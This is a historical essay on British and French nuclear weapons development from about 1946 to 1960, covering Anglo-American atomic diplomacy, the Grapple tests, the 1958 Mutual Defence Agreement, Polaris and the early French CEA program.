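A plutonium bomb is harder to design than a uranium one. Plutonium from a reactor contains an isotope that splits spontaneously, and the stray neutrons would start the chain reaction too early if the bomb fired one piece of metal into another. The Americans had therefore surrounded a ball of plutonium with high explosive and squeezed it from all sides at once, a method called implosion. The designer has to shape the explosive into "lenses", which bend many shock waves into one that closes evenly on the center, and fire all the detonators at almost exactly the same moment.

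Penney knew this design well. He had gone to Los Alamos as a specialist on ocean waves and became one of the five people who made the laboratory's main technical decisions. He watched the bombing of Nagasaki from an observation plane and later surveyed the damage on the ground. In June 1947 he began assembling a team, initially about thirty scientists and engineers. By 1 July he had finished a paper that described the Nagasaki bomb, split the work of building a copy into tasks and listed the questions that needed research. The paper was about as detailed as the description Klaus Fuchs had given the Soviet Union, according to Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Britain's First Plans for Developing an Atomic Bomb*. James Tuck, who had helped develop the lenses at Los Alamos, wrote a much fuller account at about the same time.

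The McMahon Act hindered Penney's group less than Hinton's, because Penney's could draw on what the British had learned at Los Alamos. Although the group knew the design, it still had to learn to make the lenses, build the firing circuits and shape plutonium, a metal that hardly anyone in Britain had handled before 1952. Some recruits, such as John Challens, who had worked on rockets, had no connection with Los Alamos. The group started at Fort Halstead in Kent and moved to Aldermaston in Berkshire in 1951.

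The government had hoped to test the bomb on the American range in the Pacific, but it could not get satisfactory terms, so it turned to Australia. Penney's team exploded the device inside a frigate, HMS *Plym*, anchored off the Monte Bello Islands. The explosion had a force of about 25,000 tons of TNT. The Royal Air Force received its first atomic bomb in November 1953.

### What the refusal cost

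The timetable that Portal gave the Commonwealth prime ministers in May 1946 is a rough measure of lost time. It implied that a reactor could start around the end of 1948, but Pile 1 started in October 1950, nearly two years later. Some of the delay came from the change of cooling system and some from shortages of labor and equipment. Portal may also have been too hopeful. But he already knew that American help was doubtful, so his schedule may have allowed for some of the loss. Help with the plants, of the kind Attlee had asked Truman for, might have saved a year and probably not more than two.

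According to a State Department memorandum, Roger Makins of the British embassy told Acheson in 1947 that comparatively minor American help could quickly remove the obstacles in the British program. Makins was asking for that help, so he had good reason to make it sound minor.

The cost is harder to estimate because the government hid the spending. Three weeks after the test, a Labour member, Emrys Hughes, protested in the House of Commons that ministers had spent well over £100 million on atomic research without Parliament's knowledge. Another member replied that anyone could have found precisely £100 million in the Ministry of Supply's estimates for that year. In the same exchange, recorded in Hansard (1952), the official report of debates, former minister Arthur Henderson complained that the lack of cooperation had cost both countries "many millions of pounds". Churchill, prime minister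 again since 1951, found no fault with Henderson's claim.

If Britain had spent a little over £100 million in the roughly six years since the program began, it averaged under £20 million a year. On that crude basis, a delay of one to two years cost perhaps £15–35 million. The true figure is probably toward the lower end, because most of the money went on buildings, equipment and wages that Britain would have had to pay for even with American drawings. Britain could have saved most of the £100 million only if the Americans had supplied finished bombs.

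### Uranium for information

Britain's best bargaining asset was uranium ore, most of which came from the Belgian Congo. Under the equal split of July 1946, Britain had stockpiled about 3,200 tons by late 1947 but had no production reactor to use it in, while the American program was running short. That year, members of Congress learned of the split and of the Quebec Agreement's consent clause. Brown observes that both fit poorly with Truman's new policy of getting tough with the Soviet Union. Congress was also about to consider large-scale aid to Europe, and American officials expected to be asked why the recipients were not supplying uranium in return.

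In the winter of 1947–1948 the two governments negotiated a *modus vivendi*, a temporary working arrangement. Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, gave Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy a frank account of the talks. The British arrived with cabinet instructions not to ship a single pound of their stockpile. The Americans argued that no Western country would be safe if their own bomb production suffered. Halfway through, the British delegates went home to consult, and they came back ready to give way. The arrangement took effect on 7 January 1948 on these terms:

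- The Quebec Agreement lapsed, and with it Britain's right to consent to American use of the bomb.
- For two years the United States would take everything the Congo mines produced, as well as 250 tons already on the way to Britain.
- Britain would keep little more than a working stock. If the American reserve fell below a year's needs, the two sides would earmark British ore to make up the difference, and if it fell below seven months' needs, Britain would ship the ore at once.
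- The three countries, including Canada, would exchange information in nine agreed fields, as far as their laws allowed.

Lovett assured the committee, "We stand to learn more than we give". He was trying to persuade legislators who disliked sharing to accept the deal, so he may have exaggerated. But Arneson, writing later for State Department colleagues, admitted that the United States had been more restrictive than the British wanted, and blamed the McMahon Act. The negotiators had got around the Act by arguing that some exchanges would help American defense. They recorded the arrangement as the minutes of a committee meeting so that it would not need the Senate's consent.

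*Stalking Horses* regards the loss of ore as a very serious sacrifice because it made Britain depend on an American-dominated purchasing agency. That is a fair judgment of the effect on Britain's bargaining power, but the immediate damage to the program was smaller. In September 1949, negotiators from all three governments agreed that there was enough ore for the expanded American program, the two Windscale reactors and the British enrichment plant. The article also suggests that the shortage encouraged Britain to build that plant. The shortage may have strengthened the case, but ministers had approved the plant in October 1946, more than a year before the deal.

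The consent clause soon looked more valuable than it had in January. In the summer of 1948, during the Berlin crisis, the United States sent bombers to British airfields, and the two governments had no explicit rule about when atomic weapons could be used from those bases. Attlee raised the question with Truman in December 1950. According to notes by the American diplomat Philip Jessup, Truman answered that if a man's word was no good, writing it down would not improve it. Parliament knew none of this, and in March 1951 a member was still asking whether the right to be consulted "has been lost or not" (Hansard, 1951).

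### The offers of 1949

By then the Americans already knew that Britain was making its own bomb. Donald Maclean, who handled atomic affairs at the British embassy, had told the State Department on 19 March 1948, almost two months before the British government told Parliament. (Maclean was also spying for the Soviet Union, to which he defected in 1951.) American atomic officials who visited Britain that spring also inferred this from what they saw of its plutonium program.

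The American members of the Combined Policy Committee discussed this in July. According to the State Department's *Minutes of the Meeting of the American Members* (1948), Lovett said he had never assumed Britain would not make weapons, and that the news should not affect the January deal. The members decided not to offer Britain information in any more fields. Lovett also thought the United States and Canada might persuade Britain to keep its bombs in Canada, if their joint military plans called for it.

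Eisenhower, then presiding over the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, went further. In February 1949 General Sir William Morgan, who led the British Army's staff in Washington, told the British Chiefs of Staff that Eisenhower had proposed in conversation that Britain "abandon its atomic energy programme in return for a number of bombs". Britain refused, according to The Independent, whose reporters found the minutes of the meeting decades later. It is unclear whether the cabinet ever considered the offer.

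American diplomats wanted a broader settlement, and they had reason to hurry because the arrangement for dividing the ore was about to run out. The State Department's *A Program for Tripartite Negotiations* (17 May 1949) called for talks with Britain and Canada but advised consulting leaders in Congress first. Truman met congressional leaders on 14 July, and his officials appeared before the Joint Committee twice more that month.

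The talks opened in Washington on 20 September. Three days later Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested a bomb, and the British began to press for complete collaboration, including on weapons. A summary of the first round in the State Department's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1949) notes that the British believed they had the resources and information to make and test their own weapons without it. It also describes a British program of two reactors and an enrichment plant. The ambassador, Sir Oliver Franks, accepted this as accurate but said it was not a commitment.

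Cherwell later called this restraint a bad bargain. He complained that Britain, hoping for better relations, had delayed its program and "abandoned the third pile with its foundations already in". If he was right, Britain lost time and capacity through its attempts to end the American refusal as well as through the refusal itself.

### An integrated program

When the talks resumed, Carroll Wilson, general manager of the American Atomic Energy Commission, proposed a different division of labor. Arneson (1949), in *The American Secretary of the Combined Policy Committee (Arneson)*, sent the British the text of Wilson's remarks of 2 December. The British wanted nearly everything needed to turn ore into weapons on their own soil, even if they made only a few bombs. Wilson replied that this would waste their best people. He argued that the Americans had learned a great deal since the war and had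 built large factories, so British scientists who joined the American program could quickly improve many existing bombs, whereas at home they would spend the next several years building plants.

Wilson accepted that his plan "would necessarily curtail" British weapons work for the next few years. Britain could still make components where that helped the joint effort, and he argued that its position in the partnership would improve as the partners' combined strength grew. But he did not say how many bombs Britain would receive or who would control them, and Arneson stressed that this was not a formal proposal.

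The plan made good military sense, but it carried a political risk for the British, who would have to send their best scientists to a country whose Congress had already ended cooperation once. Cherwell suspected in later years that the Americans really wanted "some of our best men". American generals doubted that Britain was a safe place for atomic plants in a war. Others in Washington saw advantages in working together. Karl Compton, who directed research for the Defense Department, said in October that British scientists would be especially useful in detecting what the Soviet Union was doing, according to the State Department's *Minutes of the Fifth Meeting of the Policy Planning Staff* (1949).

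The press soon announced a deal. *Partnership In Atomic Weapons*, a United Press report in the Wanganui Chronicle of 14 December 1949, said that Britain and Canada were willing to give up making bombs in return for looser American secrecy. That went well beyond what the British had said in September, when they were confident of making their own. The report also wrongly said that Britain had never used its right to half the Congo ore. Britain had been taking half until the modus vivendi.

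Any agreement would also have needed approval from Congress. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, and Senator Bourke Hickenlooper of the Joint Committee both opposed the plan. Defense officials confirmed that the winter talks had covered storing American bombs in Britain, according to the Otago Daily Times' *ATOMIC WEAPONS* (1950). The article added that Congress strongly opposed sharing even atomic information and would probably object even more to moving bombs onto foreign soil.

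On 2 February 1950 the British police arrested Klaus Fuchs, the head of theoretical physics at Harwell, who had confessed to passing the Soviet Union information on both atomic and hydrogen bombs. Acheson, now Secretary of State, wrote that the talks went back to the beginning and into "a deep freezer from which they did not emerge in my time". Brown judges that the case ended "any small prospect" of a joint program, and "small" seems right, given the existing opposition. Fuchs had learned much of what he betrayed at Los Alamos, under American security, but that did not help the British argument. Matters got worse when another Harwell physicist, Bruno Pontecorvo, disappeared to the Soviet Union that October and Maclean defected the next year.

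Arneson later described the modus vivendi as still governing relations between the three countries, so Brown's claim that Fuchs's confession ended it is too strong. The limited exchanges continued, and in October 1951 Congress amended the McMahon Act to allow a little more exchange on uranium purification and reactor development. Makins was unimpressed because the change still depended on American officials reading their own law generously, and he said Britain's experience of that had been "uniformly unhappy".

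The talks stopped before Britain had to choose between its own bomb and American ones, so they don't show whether sharing could have replaced the British program. Britain had refused Eisenhower's plain exchange, but not every British leader insisted on a British-made weapon. When Churchill returned to office in 1951, he thought Britain should have "the art rather than the article", meaning the ability to make bombs without necessarily making them, until Cherwell talked him out of it.

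By December 1949 Pile 1 was less than a year from starting. If Britain had given up its weapons work then, it would have had to rely on Congress, where the plan had powerful opponents, to keep the American side of the bargain. Had the Americans made the same offer in early 1946, Britain would have had much less to give up, since it had not yet built anything, although Attlee's ministers already wanted their own plants. But the Americans had less reason to make the offer then. They offered to share bombs only once Britain was well on the way to making its own and held uranium that the Americans needed.

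## How American sharing with Britain returned, 1952–1962

British ministers hoped that Britain's atomic test in October 1952 would impress Washington enough to restore the wartime partnership. But four weeks later, on 1 November, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, and Britain was behind again. A hydrogen, or thermonuclear, bomb uses an atomic explosion to make light atoms fuse, which can release far more energy than the atomic explosion alone. The November device was too bulky to drop from an aircraft. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb that drew part of its energy from fusion. In March 1954 the United States exploded a less bulky hydrogen bomb with the force of 15 million tons of TNT (15 megatons), about 600 times the force of the British test.

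Congress saw little benefit in sharing with a country that was years behind, and the spy cases were still recent. Churchill went to Washington in January 1952 expecting, by Brown's account, to shame the Truman administration into giving Britain a reasonable share, but he achieved nothing tangible. Eisenhower, who became president a year later, thought the McMahon Act treated allies unreasonably. But his adviser on atomic affairs, Lewis Strauss, had opposed the joint program in 1949 and still wanted to share less than the president did. In August 1954 Congress loosened the law enough for allies to learn how to use American weapons, but not how to design or make them.

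### The decision of July 1954

In December 1953 Churchill told Eisenhower in Bermuda that Britain did not intend to make hydrogen bombs, because the Royal Air Force thought atomic bombs were enough for most targets. His cabinet approved a British hydrogen bomb seven months later.

The American test of March 1954 did much to persuade British leaders to build a hydrogen bomb. Its fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and the protests that followed led to calls for a ban on testing. The Eisenhower administration was interested in a ban, which would have slowed the Soviet Union but also left Britain permanently without a hydrogen bomb. Penney briefed the Chiefs of Staff in March, they recommended a British hydrogen bomb, and Churchill's Defence Policy Committee agreed in June.

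The committee's stated reason was that Britain had to "maintain and strengthen our position as a world power". The First Sea Lord, Sir Rhoderick McGrigor, spoke of membership in an "Allied H-Club". In *The Nuclear Certificate*, Hennessy quotes the French writer Raymond Aron, who thought the British decision showed a wish for a "certificate of grandeur". Hennessy thinks Aron judged the mood correctly. Brown adds that ministers feared the Americans as well as the Russians. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's Secretary of State, had announced a policy of massive retaliation, and a war that the United States started could destroy British cities. A hydrogen bomb seemed to offer a way to restrain the United States while deterring the Soviet Union. The American refusal to share was only an indirect factor, in that a British hydrogen bomb might help to end it.

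When Churchill told the full cabinet about the bomb on 7 July, several ministers were angry that a committee had gone ahead without them. History News Network's *Papers show Churchill's Cabinet battles*, which draws on the Cabinet Secretary's notebooks, describes a revolt against his high-handedness. Quinlan points out that on 8 July ministers also discussed whether such a weapon was moral, which British cabinets hardly ever did. They put off the decision, but Churchill regarded it as settled. On 16 July he wrote to the Queen that preparatory work was continuing and that he had "very little doubt" what the cabinet would decide (*Letter from Prime Minister Winston Churchill to HM Queen Elizabeth*, 1954). The cabinet approved the bomb on 27 July.

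### The Grapple tests

The scientists at Aldermaston had only vague ideas of how a hydrogen bomb worked. The designs the British had learned about at Los Alamos by 1946 later proved unworkable. They learned more from the debris of Soviet tests, partly through the limited exchange that the *modus vivendi* of 1948 allowed. They did part of their calculations on an American IBM computer, but the Americans gave them no design.

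The tests, code-named Grapple, took place over the central Pacific, near Malden Island and Christmas Island.

| Test | Date | Yield in megatons | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grapple 1 | 15 May 1957 | About 0.3 | Thermonuclear design, far below its intended power |
| Grapple 2 | 31 May 1957 | 0.72–0.8 | In effect a very large atomic bomb |
| Grapple 3 | 19 June 1957 | No better than Grapple 1 | Modified version of the first design |
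| Grapple X | 8 November 1957 | 1.8 | First true thermonuclear success |
| Grapple Y | 28 April 1958 | About 3 | Much of the energy from fusion, and close to prediction |

The British government let the public believe that it had a hydrogen bomb by the summer of 1957. It described the first shot as a thermonuclear success, and until the end of the Cold War it concealed that the second was an atomic bomb whose fusion fuel had probably added nothing. William Cook, Penney's deputy, privately told the commander of the test force, "We haven't got it right". American observers probably weren't deceived.

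The Minister of Defence, Duncan Sandys, asked why the work should continue, since the bomb in the second shot met most military requirements. Cook answered that such bombs used too much expensive fissile material, could not exceed a megaton and were too big for missiles or smaller aircraft. Sandys was not convinced but let him continue the work.

### Sputnik and the October talks

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Americans had assumed their technology kept them safe, but a rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a warhead to the United States. Harold Macmillan had become prime minister after the Suez crisis brought relations with Washington to a postwar low. He saw Sputnik as an opportunity, and on 10 October he wrote to Eisenhower, a friend from the war, asking, "What are we going to do about these Russians?" and suggesting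 that the two countries pool their efforts. Strauss was passing through London, and the British used his visit to brief him.

Macmillan held talks in Washington from 23 to 25 October. The subjects included the exchange of nuclear weapons information, according to the US Department of State's *Editorial Note*. The talks ended with a Declaration of Common Purpose, and Eisenhower promised to encourage closer collaboration between the two countries' scientists. Grapple X, the first British hydrogen bomb that worked, exploded two weeks later.

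### What the agreement let Britain receive

In amendments that Eisenhower signed on 2 July 1958, Congress allowed the President to share weapon design information, non-nuclear weapon parts and fissile material with an ally that had made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons. British and American representatives signed the Mutual Defence Agreement the next day, and it took effect on 4 August. The text is in the UK Government's *Co-operation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defence Purposes* (1958). With an amendment of May 1959, which Macmillan described to the House of Commons in UK Parliament's *Atomic Energy Anglo American Agreement*, it let Britain receive:

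- classified information for defense planning, training, judging enemy capabilities, fitting American weapons to delivery systems and designing military reactors;
- other classified information on atomic weapons that would improve Britain's ability to design, develop and make them;
- one complete reactor plant for a submarine, and enriched uranium to fuel it for ten years;
- from 1959, parts of atomic weapons other than the warheads themselves, and nuclear materials, which could also go from Britain to the United States.

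The agreement ruled out transfers of finished weapons. Either government could refuse an exchange it judged an "unreasonable risk", and neither could pass what it received to a third country without permission. After ten years, either could end the exchange of information on a year's notice. American officials also had to go back to the President before they disclosed anything. The US Department of State's *Letter From Acting AEC Chairman to Eisenhower* concerns the determination he had to make before the first exchange on weapons research and design.

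That exchange took place in Washington on 27 and 28 August. The Americans described nine of their weapon designs and the British described seven. One British design impressed the Americans so much that Cook changed his remaining tests to include it. The two countries also exchanged nuclear materials. Between 1960 and 1979 Britain sent the United States 5.4 tonnes of plutonium and received 7.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 6.7 kilograms of tritium, a form of hydrogen used in bombs. Much of the uranium went into submarine fuel. These supplies replaced production at Britain's enrichment plant at Capenhurst, near Chester.

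### The price of admission

People in British government tended to believe their own work had earned the agreement. Quinlan dates the American change of attitude to the Pacific tests, which he says demonstrated British competence. After the August meetings Macmillan wrote that the Americans "were amazed to learn how much we already know", and that this had persuaded them to share more than they had probably intended. He was congratulating the scientists, so he had reason to be generous, but the meetings did go beyond a courtesy to a junior partner. Eisenhower (1958), in *Memorandum Concerning Proposed Agreement With the United Kingdom*, also noted Britain's "substantial progress" when he approved the deal, but the new law used the same phrase, so his repeating it is weak evidence of what persuaded him.

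Eisenhower committed himself to helping Britain in October 1957, when Britain had tried three times to make a hydrogen bomb work and had not yet succeeded. The timing suggests that a working hydrogen bomb was not what persuaded him. Britain had had an atomic bomb for five years by then, but had received little American help beyond some information on how to carry American bombs. What had changed that autumn was the launch of Sputnik, which Macmillan used to seek American help. Scientists, defense officials and intelligence officers on both sides also wanted the agreement, and probably helped keep it moving once the leaders had met.

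Congress, however, treated a British program as a condition. By the time it voted on 30 June 1958, Grapple X and Grapple Y had both succeeded. The bill Strauss submitted in January was looser than the one that passed. The Federation of American Scientists' newsletter *High Court Grants Dayton Passport* (1958), titled after an unrelated lead story, describes how the bill was tightened. The federation objected that the bill might spread nuclear weapons to more countries, though it accepted sharing with Britain as a special case. Senator Clinton Anderson of New Mexico shared this worry. He had the condition of "substantial progress" extended to non-nuclear parts, so that no ally could assemble what he called a "do-it-yourself" bomb kit. Senators then made clear in debate that only Britain qualified.

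The administration had wanted more discretion. Dulles told Macmillan in June that the amendments were satisfactory "though not quite what we had wanted", according to the US Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation*. So it was Congress that made an independent program a condition of American help with making weapons, mainly to stop other countries from getting the same help. Sharing with Britain was easier to defend because Britain already had the bomb. In that sense the claim is right. But a British official who understood American attitudes in 1953 could not have known that an independent program would ever secure American help, and without Sputnik it might not have done so for years.

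Britain's atomic bombs might have been enough to qualify it without a hydrogen bomb, since some senators complained that "substantial progress" had no proper definition. But the thermonuclear work gave the British more to trade in August. Within a year the United States also made narrower agreements with Canada, West Germany, Greece, the Netherlands and Turkey, which had no weapons programs. These agreements did not make them partners in weapon design.

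### American bombs on British aircraft

Britain had arranged to borrow American bombs before the Mutual Defence Agreement. In 1956 it had only fourteen atomic bombs of its own, and at the rate it was building them it could not have armed all its new long-range jets, the V-bombers, before 1961. Churchill had asked Eisenhower at Bermuda in 1953 to make up the shortfall. The 1954 change in the law let the Americans disclose the weights and dimensions of their bombs, and the two governments settled the details of the loan, called Project E, in 1957. The first bombs did not reliably fit through the doors of the British Canberra bombers, so half an inch had to be cut off each fin.

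American personnel kept and maintained the bombs on British airfields and would release them only if the President decided to in an emergency. V-bombers at three bases in Britain carried them from 1958. Britain got a larger striking force much sooner than it could have built one, but about half of its deterrent now depended on an American decision. The Royal Air Force therefore withdrew the American weapons from the main V-bomber force in 1962, once it had enough powerful British bombs, though it kept them longer on aircraft assigned to NATO.

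A state has independence in use if it can decide alone to fire its weapons, and independence in supply if it can make and maintain them without another state's help. Britain had neither with the bombs it borrowed under Project E. It had both with its own atomic bombs, although the British program had drawn on Canadian laboratories.

In June 1958 the two governments also set out how they would consult before using nuclear forces in Britain. *A matter of joint decision*, a study of this Murphy–Dean agreement, says that it covered American forces based there and British forces with American warheads. A partly censored transcript, *UK NukeReprisal Agree 7 JUN 1958* (1958), requires both governments' consent before British medium bombers carrying nuclear weapons could attack. The words immediately after this are deleted, and may well have limited the rule to bombers carrying American weapons.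 If they did not, the agreement covered more British forces than the study says, and Britain had given up more independence in using its nuclear weapons than it admitted.

### Warheads, Skybolt and Polaris

After 1958 Britain gradually gave up independence in supply, mostly to save money. It adapted an American bomb, the Mark 28, into the British Red Snow because that was cheaper than developing its own. Britain no longer needed to design every type itself, but it made and controlled these weapons, so it kept independence in use.

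Delivery was a bigger problem, since Soviet air defenses were making bombers vulnerable. In 1960 Macmillan's government decided to buy Skybolt, an American missile that a V-bomber could launch from a safe distance. At the end of 1962 the Americans abandoned it because it was costly and had done badly in tests. Britain had been counting on Skybolt to keep its nuclear force useful and had no missile of its own ready to replace it.

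Macmillan met President John F. Kennedy at Nassau, in the Bahamas, that December, and Kennedy promised him Polaris, a missile launched from submarines. Britain would build the submarines and warheads and buy the missiles. It would assign the force to NATO but could use it alone if its supreme national interests were at stake. Parts of the State Department disliked the deal, Quinlan writes, and earlier that year the Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, had made a speech notoriously unfriendly to the British and French forces. Some British ministers also doubted in 1962 that the force was worth its cost. Polaris left Britain better armed than Skybolt would have, because submarines are much harder to find than airfields, but Britain had depended on Kennedy's agreement to sell it.

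Under the restored relationship, Britain came to rely on the United States for missiles and for much of its nuclear material, but a British prime minister could still order British submarines to fire British warheads. The United States could not have stopped such a launch when it was ordered, though over some years it could have let the force decay by refusing spares and replacement missiles. Holmes (2016), in *The collapse and resurrection of the Anglo-American nuclear relationship, 1945-1958*, is therefore largely right about supply but goes too far in concluding that the restored relationship completely ended Britain's pursuit of an independent deterrent.

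Sources disagree about how far the Americans used this dependence. Quinlan finds no sign that they ever used nuclear help to pressure Britain on other matters, such as British involvement in Vietnam. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2021) suggest that they at least thought about favors in return, since President Nixon said the British could "block for us" in the European Community.

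Britain kept its nuclear force even with American help. Labour's 1964 manifesto suggested it might cancel Polaris, but Harold Wilson's new government went ahead. The British Academy's *Upgrading Britain's nuclear deterrent* quotes his Defence Secretary, Denis Healey, who pointed to the recent Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev's fall and the first Chinese test, and said that "we felt, on the whole, it was wise to continue with it". In the 1970s and 1980s, British officials wanted to be able to strike Soviet cities without depending on the United States, partly because they were unsure whether the Americans would remain reliable, but the missile they chose for this, Trident, was also American.

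## France's path to a bomb, 1940–1960

The agreement that restored American sharing with Britain in 1958 did not help France. French scientists had also worked on the wartime project, but as guests of the British in Canada, and the United States tried to limit what they could take home. France made its first bomb through a civilian body, the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA), or atomic energy commission. Several short-lived governments paid for plants that could make plutonium and then for a secret weapons office. No prime minister ordered preparations for a test until April 1958, less than two years before the first test took place.

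### The French in Montreal

In May 1939 Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team at the Collège de France in Paris took out three secret patents on the chain reaction. One covered an explosive charge and listed weapons among its uses, but was far from a bomb design, according to the official history of the commission's weapons division, CEA (2025). Early in 1940 a French agent brought back 185 liters of heavy water from Norway, the entire world stock. As France collapsed that June, the armaments minister, Raoul Dautry, sent the heavy water to England with two of Joliot's colleagues, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski, while Joliot stayed in Paris.

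Five Free French scientists later worked in the Anglo-Canadian part of the project. Halban and Kowarski worked on a heavy-water reactor, Pierre Auger on physics and Jules Guéron on chemistry. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a chemist who had spent part of 1942 with the Americans in Chicago, specialized in extracting plutonium. The Quebec Agreement prohibited informing third parties, but when de Gaulle visited Canada in July 1944, the French scientists, particularly Guéron, told him how far the Manhattan Project had progressed.

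General Groves worried most about Joliot, who had Communist ties and might pass secrets to the Soviet Union. *French Nuclear Program* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2017) describes how Groves watched Joliot and his colleagues and recorded their conversations in London. The Americans also wanted to keep German knowledge from France. In April 1945 an Anglo-American unit entered a part of Germany that French forces were about to control and seized an experimental reactor and several leading physicists, including Werner Heisenberg. *U.S. Intelligence and the French Nuclear Weapons Program* (National Security Archive, 2006) says the unit wanted both to learn what the Germans knew and to keep it from the French.

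Groves objected to Kowarski, Guéron and Goldschmidt working for the French program after the war. They reached an agreement with Washington that let them share only what they had worked on themselves in Canada. This was still useful, because it included some knowledge of reactors and plutonium chemistry. But none of them had worked at Los Alamos, as British scientists had, so the French would have to work out how to design the bomb themselves.

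### The atomic energy commission

De Gaulle's provisional government founded the CEA on 18 October 1945, more than nine months before Truman signed the McMahon Act. Under its founding ordinance, the CEA was to develop atomic energy for science, industry and national defense. This allowed for a weapon, but nobody had decided to make one. In April 1954 de Gaulle said he had created the commission because France needed to be an atomic power. By then he was out of office and attacking a treaty that would have restricted French nuclear work, so the remark is better evidence of what he thought in 1954 than in 1945. France was also desperately short of coal and oil in 1945. Service historique de la Défense's *Résistance et Dissuasion* (2019) calls nuclear energy a question of sovereignty for the liberated country and a means of rebuilding it.

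Joliot became high commissioner, in charge of the science, and Dautry ran the administration and finances. The commission answered to the head of government rather than to a ministry and had unusual control over its own money. This independence mattered under the Fourth Republic, the parliamentary regime of 1946–1958, whose governments rarely lasted long. Coutrot (1981), in *La création du Commissariat à l'énergie atomique*, finds that these governments kept strengthening the commission whatever their politics.

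The first obstacle was uranium. Joliot had obtained eight tonnes of uranium oxide from the Belgian Congo before the war, but after it the United States and Britain took everything the Congo mines produced. American intelligence officers concluded in July 1946 that France had no large source of its own and could not start an atomic program soon. *The Road to Self-Reliance of the First French Atomic Bomb* (Li, 2022) describes how the CEA responded by training prospectors, starting with a group of fifty in December 1945. They walked in lines 25 meters apart with Geiger counters, and a team could cover up to 20 hectares a day. In November 1948 they confirmed an important vein at La Crouzille, near Limoges. France had produced 60 tons of uranium by September 1952, and by 1955 the CEA was calling it the leading producer in Western Europe. The loss of Congo ore probably delayed France by several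 years, but it also led the French to find a supply that the United States could not cut off.

The first French reactor, Zoé, started on 15 December 1948. It ran on uranium oxide and heavy water, produced only a few kilowatts and served for experiments. In 1949 chemists extracted the first milligram of French plutonium from its fuel. Joliot meanwhile said publicly that he and his colleagues would refuse if the government asked them to make an atomic bomb. The government dismissed him in April 1950 because of his ties to the Communist Party. His successor, Francis Perrin, did not want a bomb either. In July 1951 he opposed building reactors to produce plutonium, since the army might want to use it.

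### The plutonium plan of 1952

Félix Gaillard, the junior minister responsible for the CEA, changed the commission's course in August 1951 by persuading its researchers to plan for industrial production. He argued that their budget would be safe only if they could soon show practical results. Goldschmidt had interested him in nuclear questions in 1949, when Gaillard was a young member of parliament.

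The CEA chose plutonium over enriched uranium. Its scientists knew little about enrichment, the government was unlikely to pay for a separation plant, and France did not yet have enough uranium to feed one. Goldschmidt, however, knew how to extract plutonium. The CEA then had to choose a moderator, the material that slows neutrons so that they split uranium more easily. Heavy water absorbs few neutrons, so a small reactor that uses it needs less uranium, but Kowarski calculated that a large one would need hundreds of tons of heavy water at a prohibitive price. The French therefore chose graphite. They planned one reactor to make 15 kilograms of plutonium a year, another with twice the power, and a chemical plant able to separate 45 kilograms. On 3 July 1952 the National Assembly approved 37.7 billion francs over five years. The CEA built the plants at Marcoule, in the south.

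Historians disagree about whether this was a military plan. Li argues that civilian needs determined the choice of plutonium and that nobody mentioned military use in the parliamentary debate. But Soutou (2011), in *La France et la non-prolifération nucléaire*, sees obvious military motives in the reactors' design. Operators could change the fuel while the reactors were running, so they could remove it after a short time. This matters for a bomb because fuel left in longer builds up more plutonium-240, the isotope that makes implosion necessary.

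Li is right that the scientists had good civilian reasons for plutonium, but wrong about the debate. The CEA's history quotes Gaillard's reply that same day to Communist deputies who had proposed an amendment banning French nuclear weapons. He said it would be strange for France to renounce them on principle when so many countries on both sides of the Iron Curtain were making weapons of mass destruction. The Assembly rejected the amendment by a large majority. It had not voted to build a bomb, but it had funded plants that could supply enough plutonium for several bombs a year, based on Soutou's figure of five to ten kilograms each.

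### The European treaties

Five weeks before that vote, the French government had signed a treaty that contradicted the plan. The European Defence Community would have created a common army of six countries, so that West Germany could rearm without an army of its own. Its treaty forbade any member to produce more than 500 grams of plutonium a year, about one-ninetieth of what the separation plant at Marcoule could handle. The limit was mainly meant to keep West Germany from making a bomb, but since the members had equal rights, France would have had to accept it too. The United States firmly supported the treaty.

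Pierre Guillaumat, who had succeeded Dautry as the CEA's administrator in 1951, campaigned against the limit. The National Assembly rejected the treaty on 30 August 1954. Soutou calls the plutonium clause one of the essential reasons for the defeat, and the least known. De Gaulle had attacked the treaty that April, complaining that it would take away France's army as well as its access to nuclear weapons.

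The problem came back in the negotiations for Euratom, the European atomic community. Early drafts of the treaty would have barred members from military nuclear work, or at least required the other members' consent. French negotiators eventually obtained an exemption for military material in the 1957 treaty. In these disputes, France faced a kind of American pressure that Britain had not. Washington had refused to help Britain make plutonium, but it backed a treaty that would have stopped France from making more than a token amount with its own money and uranium.

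### December 1954

Pierre Mendès France was the prime minister who brought the question of building a bomb to the cabinet. He took office in June 1954, a month after Vietnamese forces captured the French garrison at Dien Bien Phu and effectively ended French rule in Indochina. In November he set up a committee on nuclear explosives under General Jean Crépin. On 24 December it gave him a plan for two more reactors able to make 70 to 80 kilograms of plutonium a year, a weapons office inside the CEA, a test site in the Sahara and a network to detect other countries' tests.

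Two days later Mendès France met ministers and senior officials at the Foreign Ministry. They concluded that France had to decide to start making nuclear weapons and nuclear submarines, that it should keep the weapons decision secret, and that the defense minister would bring a draft decision to the cabinet. The cabinet never made the decision, because the Assembly brought the government down in February 1955.

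The CEA's history describes this meeting as the political decision to build a French bomb, but the National Security Archive holds that France had made no such decision by the mid-1950s. The Archive is formally correct. Within days of the meeting, however, the CEA had a Bureau d'études générales ("general studies office") whose actual job was to design and make a nuclear device. Mendès France let the work begin before he had the cabinet's approval, and it continued after he left office.

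### Money, Suez and the second agreement

Colonel Albert Buchalet, whom Guillaumat knew from the Resistance, took charge of the office. The French secret service paid for the office's site at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris, and provided a cover story for the purchase. On 20 May 1955 Edgar Faure's government signed an agreement between the CEA and the armed forces for a third reactor, a plutonium plant and a nuclear-powered ship, with 20 billion francs from the defense budget. A secret decree the same day approved a military atomic plan worth 100 billion francs, more than twice the sum voted in 1952. The government was now funding a weapons program, though it had not yet told the CEA to make a bomb.

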